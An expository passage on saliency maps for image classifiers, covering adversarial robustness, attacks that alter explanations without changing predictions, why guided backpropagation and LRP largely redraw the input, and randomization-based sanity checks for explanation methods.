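If ordinary saliency maps look noisy partly because networks use non-robust features, training a network not to use those features should make the maps clearer. Adversarial training does this by altering training images to raise the loss and teaching the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The first-layer weights also became more localized and easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues cite a later observation by Dimitris Tsipras and others that the gradients of robust networks tend to look more meaningful.

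They explain this with a simple two-class model. Suppose images have two pixels, with averages of (1, 0.1) for one class and (−1, −0.1) for the other, and variances of 1 and 0.01. The best ordinary classifier divides each average by its variance, so its gradient is (1, 10). The second pixel looks ten times as important because its values vary so little that even a small difference between the classes is informative. But the classes differ much less in that pixel than in the first, so a small attack could reverse the difference.

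In their analysis, robust training replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a stronger attack. With $\lambda=1$, the variances become about 2.62 and 1.11, and the gradient is about (0.38, 0.09). It now points roughly from one class average to the other, which is the direction a person would see as the difference between the classes.

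The ordinary gradient in this example is accurate, because the ordinary classifier does depend more on the second pixel. The clearer gradient describes a different classifier. Retraining a network for robustness may therefore give more readable pictures without explaining the original network.

Robust training also remains only partly successful. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested publicly available robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. For 11 of them, accuracy fell from between 69.6% and 79.1% on unaltered photographs to between 38.8% and 53.6% when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. More robust classifiers exist, but such small changes still defeat many models designed to resist them. According to the paper's title, a robust classifier also does not necessarily group objects as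 people do.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

An attacker can also change a saliency map without changing the predicted label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that would alter the map as much as possible under this constraint. In one example, the network correctly recognized a trailer truck before and after the change, but the highlighted region moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

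They also changed each pixel value at random by 8 steps up or down. On average over 512 ImageNet photographs, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed among the top 1,000. The exact ranking of pixels in a saliency map can therefore be unstable even without an attacker, although the general shape of the maps changed much less. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

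Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by altering photographs to produce heatmaps of their choice. They could make the heatmap for a dog look like the heatmap for a cat, or spell out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. They tested six explanation methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, on VGG-16 with 100 photographs for each method. The network's labels all stayed the same, and its outputs hardly changed.

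A two-pixel example shows how a small change to an image can move its saliency without changing the score. Let the score be $S=\max(x_1,x_2)$. For the image (0.50, 0.49), the score is 0.50 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (0.49, 0.50), the score is the same and the gradient is (0, 1). All the saliency has moved to the other pixel because the function has a sharp bend between the two images. A linear score has no bends, so its gradient never changes. Attacks on saliency maps therefore depend on the places where a network is not linear, and the nearly linear behaviour that makes labels easy to attack can't explain them.

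Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is limited by how strongly the network bends and how far the image moves. They suggest computing the explanation with a smooth function in place of each ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big).$$

A small $\beta$ rounds off the bends. In the two-pixel example, the score can be written as $x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth version at $\beta=1$ gives nearly identical gradients for the two images, about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). On real photographs, both this smoothing and SmoothGrad largely restored the original maps, but SmoothGrad needs many more backward passes. The smoothed map, however, describes a slightly different network.

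Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in each image, and that this sensitivity differs between the two. That accuracy doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why a network classified a scan as malignant and gets different answers for two scans that look the same.

A person who controls the model can change its explanations without changing the images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows why they have so much freedom to do this. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every natural image. The scores $x_1$, $x_2$ and $100x_1-99x_2$ then agree on all natural images, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). The network's behaviour on natural images determines how the score changes between those images, but not how it changes in directions that lead away from them.

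*Don't trust your eyes* applies a similar idea to activation maximization. It adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesized image. A unit in the last layer still responds to feathers in photographs, but for synthesized images the circuit switches the unit to a different signal, so activation maximization produces a doughnut or the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced top-1 accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique made the pictures for all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

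Such tampering requires full access to the network, and the researchers say it may rarely be plausible in practice. It proves that a unit's synthesized image can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs, but not that the two are unrelated in an ordinary network. An auditor who suspects tampering can compare the synthesized image with the photographs that activate the unit most, because the added circuit barely changes the unit's response to photographs.

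## Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation largely redraw the input

A deconvnet picture depends on the unit a researcher selects and on the pooling switches recorded from the photograph during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also uses the photograph's ReLU masks, the record of which ReLUs received a positive input. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) tested whether the unit or this information from the photograph matters more. It kept the switches and masks from one photograph and changed the selected unit, and the picture barely changed.

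### Changing the unit but not the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the network's switches and masks. They then ran the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient backward from the last pooling layer and from the class scores. At each layer, they started from the most active unit, from a random unit that still gave a picture, and from a random mixture of all the units. Each method's pictures looked almost the same whichever of these they started from, especially at the class scores.

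This is a problem for how Zeiler and Fergus interpreted their projections. They chose the nine photographs that activated each feature map most, so the photographs characterize the map before the backward pass begins. If all nine patches contain a dog's face, the redrawn patches will too, even if the backward pass starts from a different unit. A viewer may then credit the deconvnet with information that came from the choice of photographs.

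The same experiment could test the feature map whose projections showed the grass behind various objects. It would use the same nine photographs but start the projections from another feature map at the same position. If the grass still stood out, the projections would be weak evidence of what the original map responds to.

Mahendran and Vedaldi got less sharp deconvnet pictures than Zeiler and Fergus did. They suspected that Zeiler and Fergus's modified AlexNet was the reason, but could not obtain a copy to check. They also judged the pictures by eye. The effect was strongest in the deepest layers, while Zeiler and Fergus mostly showed layers 2 to 5. The original projections may therefore depend on the unit somewhat more than these results suggest.

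Activation maximization avoids this problem because it starts from noise instead of a carefully chosen photograph and computes new switches and masks at every step.

### Eight ways to run a network backwards

To find out which part of the backward pass makes the pictures sharp, Mahendran and Vedaldi varied three choices independently. A pooling layer can return each value to the position its switch recorded or always to the centre of the region. At a ReLU, the program can apply the forward mask or ignore it, and it can remove negative returning signals or keep them. This gives eight combinations. Three of them, all with switches, are the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. (Mahendran and Vedaldi call the last of these DeSaliNet, which Arras and colleagues describe as a reinvention of guided backpropagation.)

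In pictures made from a photograph of a trilobite, the object's edges were clear only in the four combinations that removed negative signals. With both ReLU rules and no switches, the picture was still recognizable and arguably crisper than the deconvnet's. Zeiler and Fergus had credited the switches with making their projections look like pieces of the input photograph, but the backward ReLU seems to matter more.

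The switches nevertheless contain a lot of information. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained decoders to reconstruct photographs from a network's output together with its switches, its masks or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone, and 46% lower with both than with the masks alone. A trained decoder can evidently use the switches better than a fixed backward pass does.

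They compare this information to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase of a wave determines where its peaks lie. Edges in the image remain recognizable if one keeps the phases but randomizes the strengths of the waves. Switches and masks similarly record where filters responded but not how strongly. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't explain how the backward pass turns this record into a picture.

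### How random filters redraw a patch

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offer a mechanism for this behavior in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They begin with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a layer that computes the class scores. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

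Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_i$ the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the chosen class. Guided backpropagation draws the following pattern at the patch's position:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,v_i)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i^{\top}y>0]\;w_i.$$

The argument that this pattern resembles $y$ has four steps:

1. The forward mask keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch.
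2. Each of these filters is the sum of a part that points along $y$ and a part perpendicular to it. The mask depends only on the first part, so the perpendicular parts are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and they average to zero.
3. The part along $y$ is positive for every filter that remains. Its average length is the average of the positive half of a normal distribution, $c\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8c$. Therefore
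$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\mid w^{\top}y>0\big]=c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$
4. The backward ReLU makes every coefficient $\max(0,v_i)$ zero or positive. The coefficients are independent of the filters, so with enough filters the weighted sum also points along $y$.

A gradient uses $v_i$ itself, which is negative as often as positive, so the contributions along $y$ cancel on average and leave noise.

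Eight filters are enough to show the effect. Suppose the patch is (1, 0). The filters (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2) respond to it, and their four opposites, such as (−2, −1), do not. The weights from the four responding filters to class A are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and each opposite filter has the same weight as the filter it negates. The weights to class B are the same but with their signs reversed.

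| Method | Picture for class A | Picture for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Deconvnet without pooling | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Guided backpropagation points in roughly the direction of the patch for both classes, while the gradient reverses completely from one class to the other. With more filters, the second number in the guided backpropagation pictures would tend to shrink relative to the first.

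The formula in step 3 divides the patch by its norm, $\|y\|$, so the pattern keeps the patch's direction but loses its strength. For example, the patches (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). Nie and colleagues claim that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the whole image, but their corrected proof works only if all patches have the same norm, which is rarely true of photographs. Without that assumption, the argument still predicts a copy of the input that doesn't depend on the class, but the copy is distorted, with faint patches as prominent as strong ones.

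### Pooling, filter size and depth

A deconvnet has no forward mask, so without pooling it adds up all the filters with positive weights to the class, including those that did not respond to the patch. Opposite filters then cancel, as in the example. Nie and colleagues prove that the result is noise when the weights are random.

Max pooling supplies most of the missing mask. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the largest value in a pooling region is usually positive, and the switches mainly send the signal back to filters that responded. But the switches don't match the mask exactly, because they select a value even when every value in a region is zero, and they skip a positive response when the same region contains a stronger one. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

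They tested this on a network with random weights and 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable picture of a cat, while the deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. When they added max pooling, the deconvnet's picture became recognizable too, and the other two hardly changed.

Small filters help because the average needs fewer filters when each has fewer weights. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer whose filters each have $p$ weights needs at most about $p/\epsilon^2$ filters for an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring some smaller factors. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires at most about 2,700 filters. A fully connected unit on a whole 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so the same formula gives about 15 million units.

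The experiments fit this estimate. Guided backpropagation produced only noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and smaller images, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The argument largely holds for deeper networks with random weights, because the signals that return to the first layer are approximately independent normal variables with mean zero, like the weights $v_i$ in the small network. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine details of the photograph.

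### What training changes

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, because their filters no longer point equally in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, for example, so a patch without edges may activate few of them and disappear from the visualization. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. In the trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation left out some of the background that it had drawn when the weights were random.

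To explain why the class still makes little difference, Nie and colleagues compare the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer. They infer from the weights' similar distributions that the backward pass from either unit gives almost the same picture. This doesn't follow, because two sets of weights can have the same distribution but emphasize different inputs, as (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) do. For trained networks, the claim that both methods largely redraw the input therefore depends more on experiments than on the theory.

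The largest experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random, made a picture for each class, and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for gradients than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, both in a VGG-16 with random weights and in a trained one.

This supports the claim that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet hardly depend on the class, but is weaker evidence that gradients mark the right pixels for each class. The distance was also large in the random network, where the classes mean nothing. Two noisy maps can be far apart pixel by pixel even when both are brightest on the same object. This may be why Mahendran and Vedaldi, who compared the pictures by eye, reported that gradients from AlexNet's class scores barely changed with the class either.

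In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same, as they should if these methods redraw the image, which had hardly changed. The change in the gradient map is harder to interpret, since Ghorbani and colleagues could alter gradient maps just as easily without changing the label.

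Nie and colleagues tested which layers matter by loading VGG-16's trained weights from the first layer upwards and leaving the rest random. Each additional group of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background. Once all the groups had at least some trained weights, loading the rest, including the fully connected layers, made almost no difference.

They also randomized one layer at a time in an otherwise trained network. Randomizing the first layer blurred the picture. Randomizing a layer in the third group gave a sharp picture that kept much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth group gave a sharp picture with little background. The early convolutional weights therefore shape the picture more than the later ones.

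These results contradict Nie and colleagues' stronger claim that the pictures are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The network uses its early filters to classify the photograph, and the pictures partly reflect which patches pass through those filters. The pictures also differ from the output of a simple edge detector, which also marks edges in the background. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack is further evidence that the trained network affects the pictures, since invisible changes to a photograph could not reshape a picture that only copied it. The pictures do not show how the later layers choose one class over another.

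### Products of non-negative matrices

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains why some other methods lose the same information for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which ranked first in Samek and colleagues' pixel-flipping tests, has several versions. In the version called the $z^+$ rule, each unit divides its relevance only among inputs that contributed positively. If three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −3, they receive shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

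Each layer of the backward pass then multiplies the signal by a matrix that contains no negative numbers. For example, suppose every layer has two units, and a unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. The signals for two classes become more alike at every layer:

| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
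| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of matrices grows. The matrices must themselves approach a limit, and no column of that limit may be zero or perpendicular to another column. All the columns of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector $c$, so one can write it as $c\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting signal $v$,

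$$(c\gamma^{\top})\,v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c.$$

The starting signal affects only the number in brackets, which sets the picture's overall strength and possibly its sign. Rescaling the picture for display removes any difference in strength.

Negative numbers can prevent this convergence. If each layer turns the signal $(a,b)$ into $(a-b,\;a+b)$, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the two signals remain perpendicular through any number of layers. However, Sixt and colleagues found that a common version of LRP still converged even though it includes some negative contributions.

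The theorem covers methods that use the $z^+$ rule, including deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one version of LRP. It doesn't cover the simplest version of LRP, which is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in networks built from ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers. It also doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, whose filters keep their negative weights. Their backward ReLU also blocks different units for different signals, so the backward pass isn't multiplication by a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis for these two methods.

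A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, the columns became identical, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence because each unit receives signals from only a small neighbourhood.

Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from pairs of random signals at the last layer and compared the resulting signals at earlier layers. For most of the modified rules, including guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the two signals point in the same direction.

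They also compared pictures for the correct class with pictures for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ rule produced almost the same picture for both classes.

DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference image, was the only modified rule Sixt and colleagues tested that passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

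Using a different rule for the last few layers helps only partly. In VGG-16, applying the simplest LRP rule to the fully connected layers made the picture depend on the later weights again, but those weights mainly brightened or dimmed whole regions. The fine detail stayed much the same, as it does in Guided Grad-CAM.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ methods by showing that both remove terms that would turn the backward signal away from the layer's activations. They also extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to any random weights with no preferred direction. Their argument for deeper networks assumes that a layer's filters are perpendicular and equal in length, which is approximately true of random filters with many weights but may not be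 of trained ones.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pictures show the input information a network uses to make its decision. This may be partly right for a trained network, since its filters determine which image patches remain in the picture. But their theorem also predicts that a random network will produce a good copy of the image, so a picture's resemblance to the input can't show what a network uses.

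### Outlining the main object

A picture that doesn't depend on the class can still show where the main object is. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object. For each photograph, they made a picture for the highest class score and passed it to GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. The table gives the overlap between the region GrabCut found and the region people outlined, as a percentage of the total area they cover.

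| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 |

An earlier method reached 57.3% using hand-drawn boxes for 60,000 images, and gradients and guided backpropagation did nearly as well without any boxes. Fewer than half of the 445 test categories were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned, which suggests that the pictures can also outline unfamiliar kinds of object. Some of the accuracy comes from GrabCut, which reached 46.27% when it started from the same blurred blob for every photograph.

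The deconvnet did little better than the blob. It lacks the ReLU masks, which seem necessary for separating an object from its background. Guided backpropagation gave much sharper pictures than the gradient but no better outlines, perhaps because GrabCut works better with a diffuse patch than with edges.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers took so long to notice the problem partly because it doesn't show up in photographs with only one kind of object. They think the maps may still be adequate for some medical images, such as brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain and can be predicted from local details. But if a scan shows two diseases, the maps could highlight evidence of both without showing which evidence belongs to which diagnosis.

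## Randomizing the weights to test a saliency method

Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found problems with guided backpropagation by analysing how it sends a signal backwards. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that works for any method without such analysis. The check is to randomize the network's weights, destroying what it has learned, then make the map again and see whether it changes. They use "saliency map" for any heatmap that marks the relevant parts of an input, not only for gradients. Guided backpropagation failed the check, but later work showed that the outcome also depends on how researchers compare the maps, which layers they randomize and what the network was trained to do.

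### Three ways to destroy what a network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues use three procedures:

1. Cascading randomization replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the last two layers, and so on down to the first. The researcher makes a new map at every stage.
2. Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.
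3. Label randomization shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it classifies more than 95% of them "correctly". The network can only memorize these labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance.

Replacing weights takes almost no time, but *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes label randomization as extremely time-consuming because a network needs long training and special settings to memorize random labels.

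If a saliency map stays the same after the learned weights are randomized, it can't explain what the network learned. A map that changes isn't necessarily a good explanation, though, since a program that output random noise seeded by the weights would always pass the test. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, therefore describes sensitivity to the weights as a necessary but not sufficient condition. Grad-CAM, for example, meets this condition but can still highlight regions that the network ignores.

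### Which maps changed

Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%, whose weights they randomized in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They ran the label test only on these two datasets.

They compared maps using the rank correlation between pixel values, with and without their signs. For ImageNet they added two measures designed for pictures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The other measure correlates histograms of the edge directions in each part of the map.

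| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed | Not described separately |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Signs changed, but the digit's shape remained |

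The most striking example is an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age. Guided backpropagation produced nearly indistinguishable pictures of it for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

Whether a method is said to pass the test doesn't always match its measured scores. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that for some methods the measures showed a change while the pictures looked much the same.

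The label test is hard to interpret because a map that marks the digit may be correct both for a network trained on true labels and for one trained on random labels. A network that has memorized random labels for handwritten digits still has to distinguish the images, and the digit is the only thing in each image. Its output for a new image therefore depends on the digit's pixels, even though its predicted label is right only by chance.

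### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several kinds of saliency map and found a strong resemblance, especially to guided backpropagation and its variants. When they multiplied a photograph by its detected edges, the result also looked much like the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM pictures.

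This shows that a plausible picture is poor evidence of a good explanation. If a viewer expects a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, a picture of that outline seems to confirm that expectation, even when an edge detector produced the picture.

It doesn't show that every picture with clear edges is independent of the network. Adebayo and colleagues explain why with a network that applies one filter, a ReLU and a sum. In a one-dimensional version, suppose each unit computes twice the next pixel minus the current one, and the score is

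$$S=\sum_i \max(0,\;2x_{i+1}-x_i).$$

For the image (3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1), all the units are active except the one at the edge, where 2 × 1 − 3 is negative. The derivatives for the four inner pixels are 1, 2, −1 and 1, so the two pixels beside the edge get 2 and −1, while the other two get 1. Even a plain gradient can therefore mark edges, because different ReLUs are active there, although its values come from the filter's weights.

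*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method called SEAMS, whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the maps from a trained network and a fully randomized one had a correlation of only 0.278, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped. A resemblance to edges is a reason to run the randomization test, but it can't show by itself whether a method depends on the trained weights.

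### Signs, noise and smooth maps

Some methods multiply each pixel by its derivative, so part of the map comes directly from the image. Take an image with the pixels (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) and multiply it by two unrelated random gradients:

| Random gradient | Map with signs | Map without signs |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1, 3) | (2, −0.8, 0.1, 0) | (2, 0.8, 0.1, 0) |
| (−1, 2, −2, 1) | (−1, 1.6, −0.2, 0) | (1, 1.6, 0.2, 0) |

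If the signs are dropped, both maps are bright on the first two pixels and dark on the others, and their rank correlation is 0.8. If the signs are kept, the rank correlation is −1. Averaged over many random gradients, the correlation between the signed maps would be zero, but the correlation between the unsigned maps would stay positive because the image is the same.

This explains a dispute about integrated gradients. An early workshop paper from the group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced this result to the group's decisions to ignore the signs of attributions and to include pixels whose attribution is zero whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and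 with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero as they randomized the network. When they ignored the signs and counted only the pixels that were not black, it fell to about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying an image of a digit by random numbers had almost the same correlation, 0.424.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* answers this objection by reporting correlations both with and without signs. It still objects that a person who sees an unsigned map could mistake a random network for a trained one. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualizations need more care, and they do not claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that multiplying by the input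 makes maps similar regardless of the weights. They add that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

Noise causes the opposite error, because it makes a method look more sensitive than it is. In each small window, SSIM multiplies a comparison of the two maps' average values by a comparison of their patterns. For maps $A$ and $B$, the comparison of patterns is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

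where $c$ is a small constant. If either map is unrelated noise, the covariance is near zero, and so is the score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that meaningless static would therefore do extremely well on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so their low similarity after randomization may partly reflect this.

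Two smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even when their brightest pixels are in different places. The maps (1.2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.2) are brightest at opposite ends, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a case in which the maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between the most important tenth of each map was only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Whether a method seems to pass the randomization test can therefore depend on which of these numbers a researcher reports.

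### What a partly randomized network still computes

Binder and colleagues also question randomizing the weights from the top layer down. They start from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than gradients under randomization, but substantially better when they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the class probability fell.

One reason is that the lower layers remain trained until late in the procedure. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the layers above. Suppose half the inputs to a randomized unit have an activation of 10 and the other half have an activation of 1. If the strong inputs contribute a positive total, the chance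 that the weak ones contribute more is about 3%.

Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy a layer's output past the layers that follow. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then hardly change either. A faithful map therefore has to change only if randomizing the weights changes how the network uses the image.

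These arguments explain why a good map might change little after partial randomization, but they don't explain the bone X-ray, where every weight was random. The blurring test doesn't settle the matter either, because guided backpropagation outlines the main object well, and blurring that object will usually lower the score whether or not the map depends on the class. Several of the researchers had also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on the randomization test and well on the blurring test, although their mathematical points don't depend on this.

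Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights should change its explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. In the 2023 conference version, they also call the test inadequate for ranking.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. In MNIST, and often in ImageNet, the image contains one central object that determines the label. An untrained network may respond mainly to that object, just as a trained one does. The maps for the two networks would then be alike because both correctly show what the networks respond to, not because the method ignores the weights.

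They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks $t$ that could involve the same image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x).$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. The original test used only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image.

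In one experiment, the bottom half of some digits was deleted, and a network was trained to recognize which images were incomplete. In another, a rectangle, a circle or nothing was added to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. These maps differed from the maps for a network with random weights.

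They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the group of five classes that included espresso, never from the group that included baboon. After training, both methods marked only the espresso, whereas both methods marked both halves for a random network and for one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect something that a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and "baboon" was not one of the network's classes. The network may have learned to filter out baboons before its later layers, which would remove them from the maps for every class. The experiment doesn't test whether guided backpropagation can separate the evidence for two classes that the network was trained to recognize, and the earlier experiments with cats and dogs suggest that it usually can't.

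The test's results depend on the kind of network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) compared three object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They scored the changes by eye, giving higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
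| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so for that detector it gives the ordinary gradient. Randomizing the weights of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM scores even when the pattern shifted across the image. The scores come from 15 randomly chosen detections, so they are more useful as an illustration of the detector's effect than as a measurement of it.

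### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test. Their "smooth" version averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from being noisy. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up, which disrupts the trained features immediately.

Averaging raised the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods and barely changed those of guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had widened the gap, as Binder and colleagues argued, but about nine tenths of it remained.

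The "efficient" version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map after randomization, and $p_i$ the share of pixels whose values fall into bin $i$. A larger increase counts as better. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods, which reverses the original result.

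That reversal deserves caution because the formula ignores where the values are. If the map (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), the importance has moved to a different pixel, but the complexity is unchanged, so the score is zero. Maps of pure noise, which should always rank last, also ranked above some real methods in a few settings.

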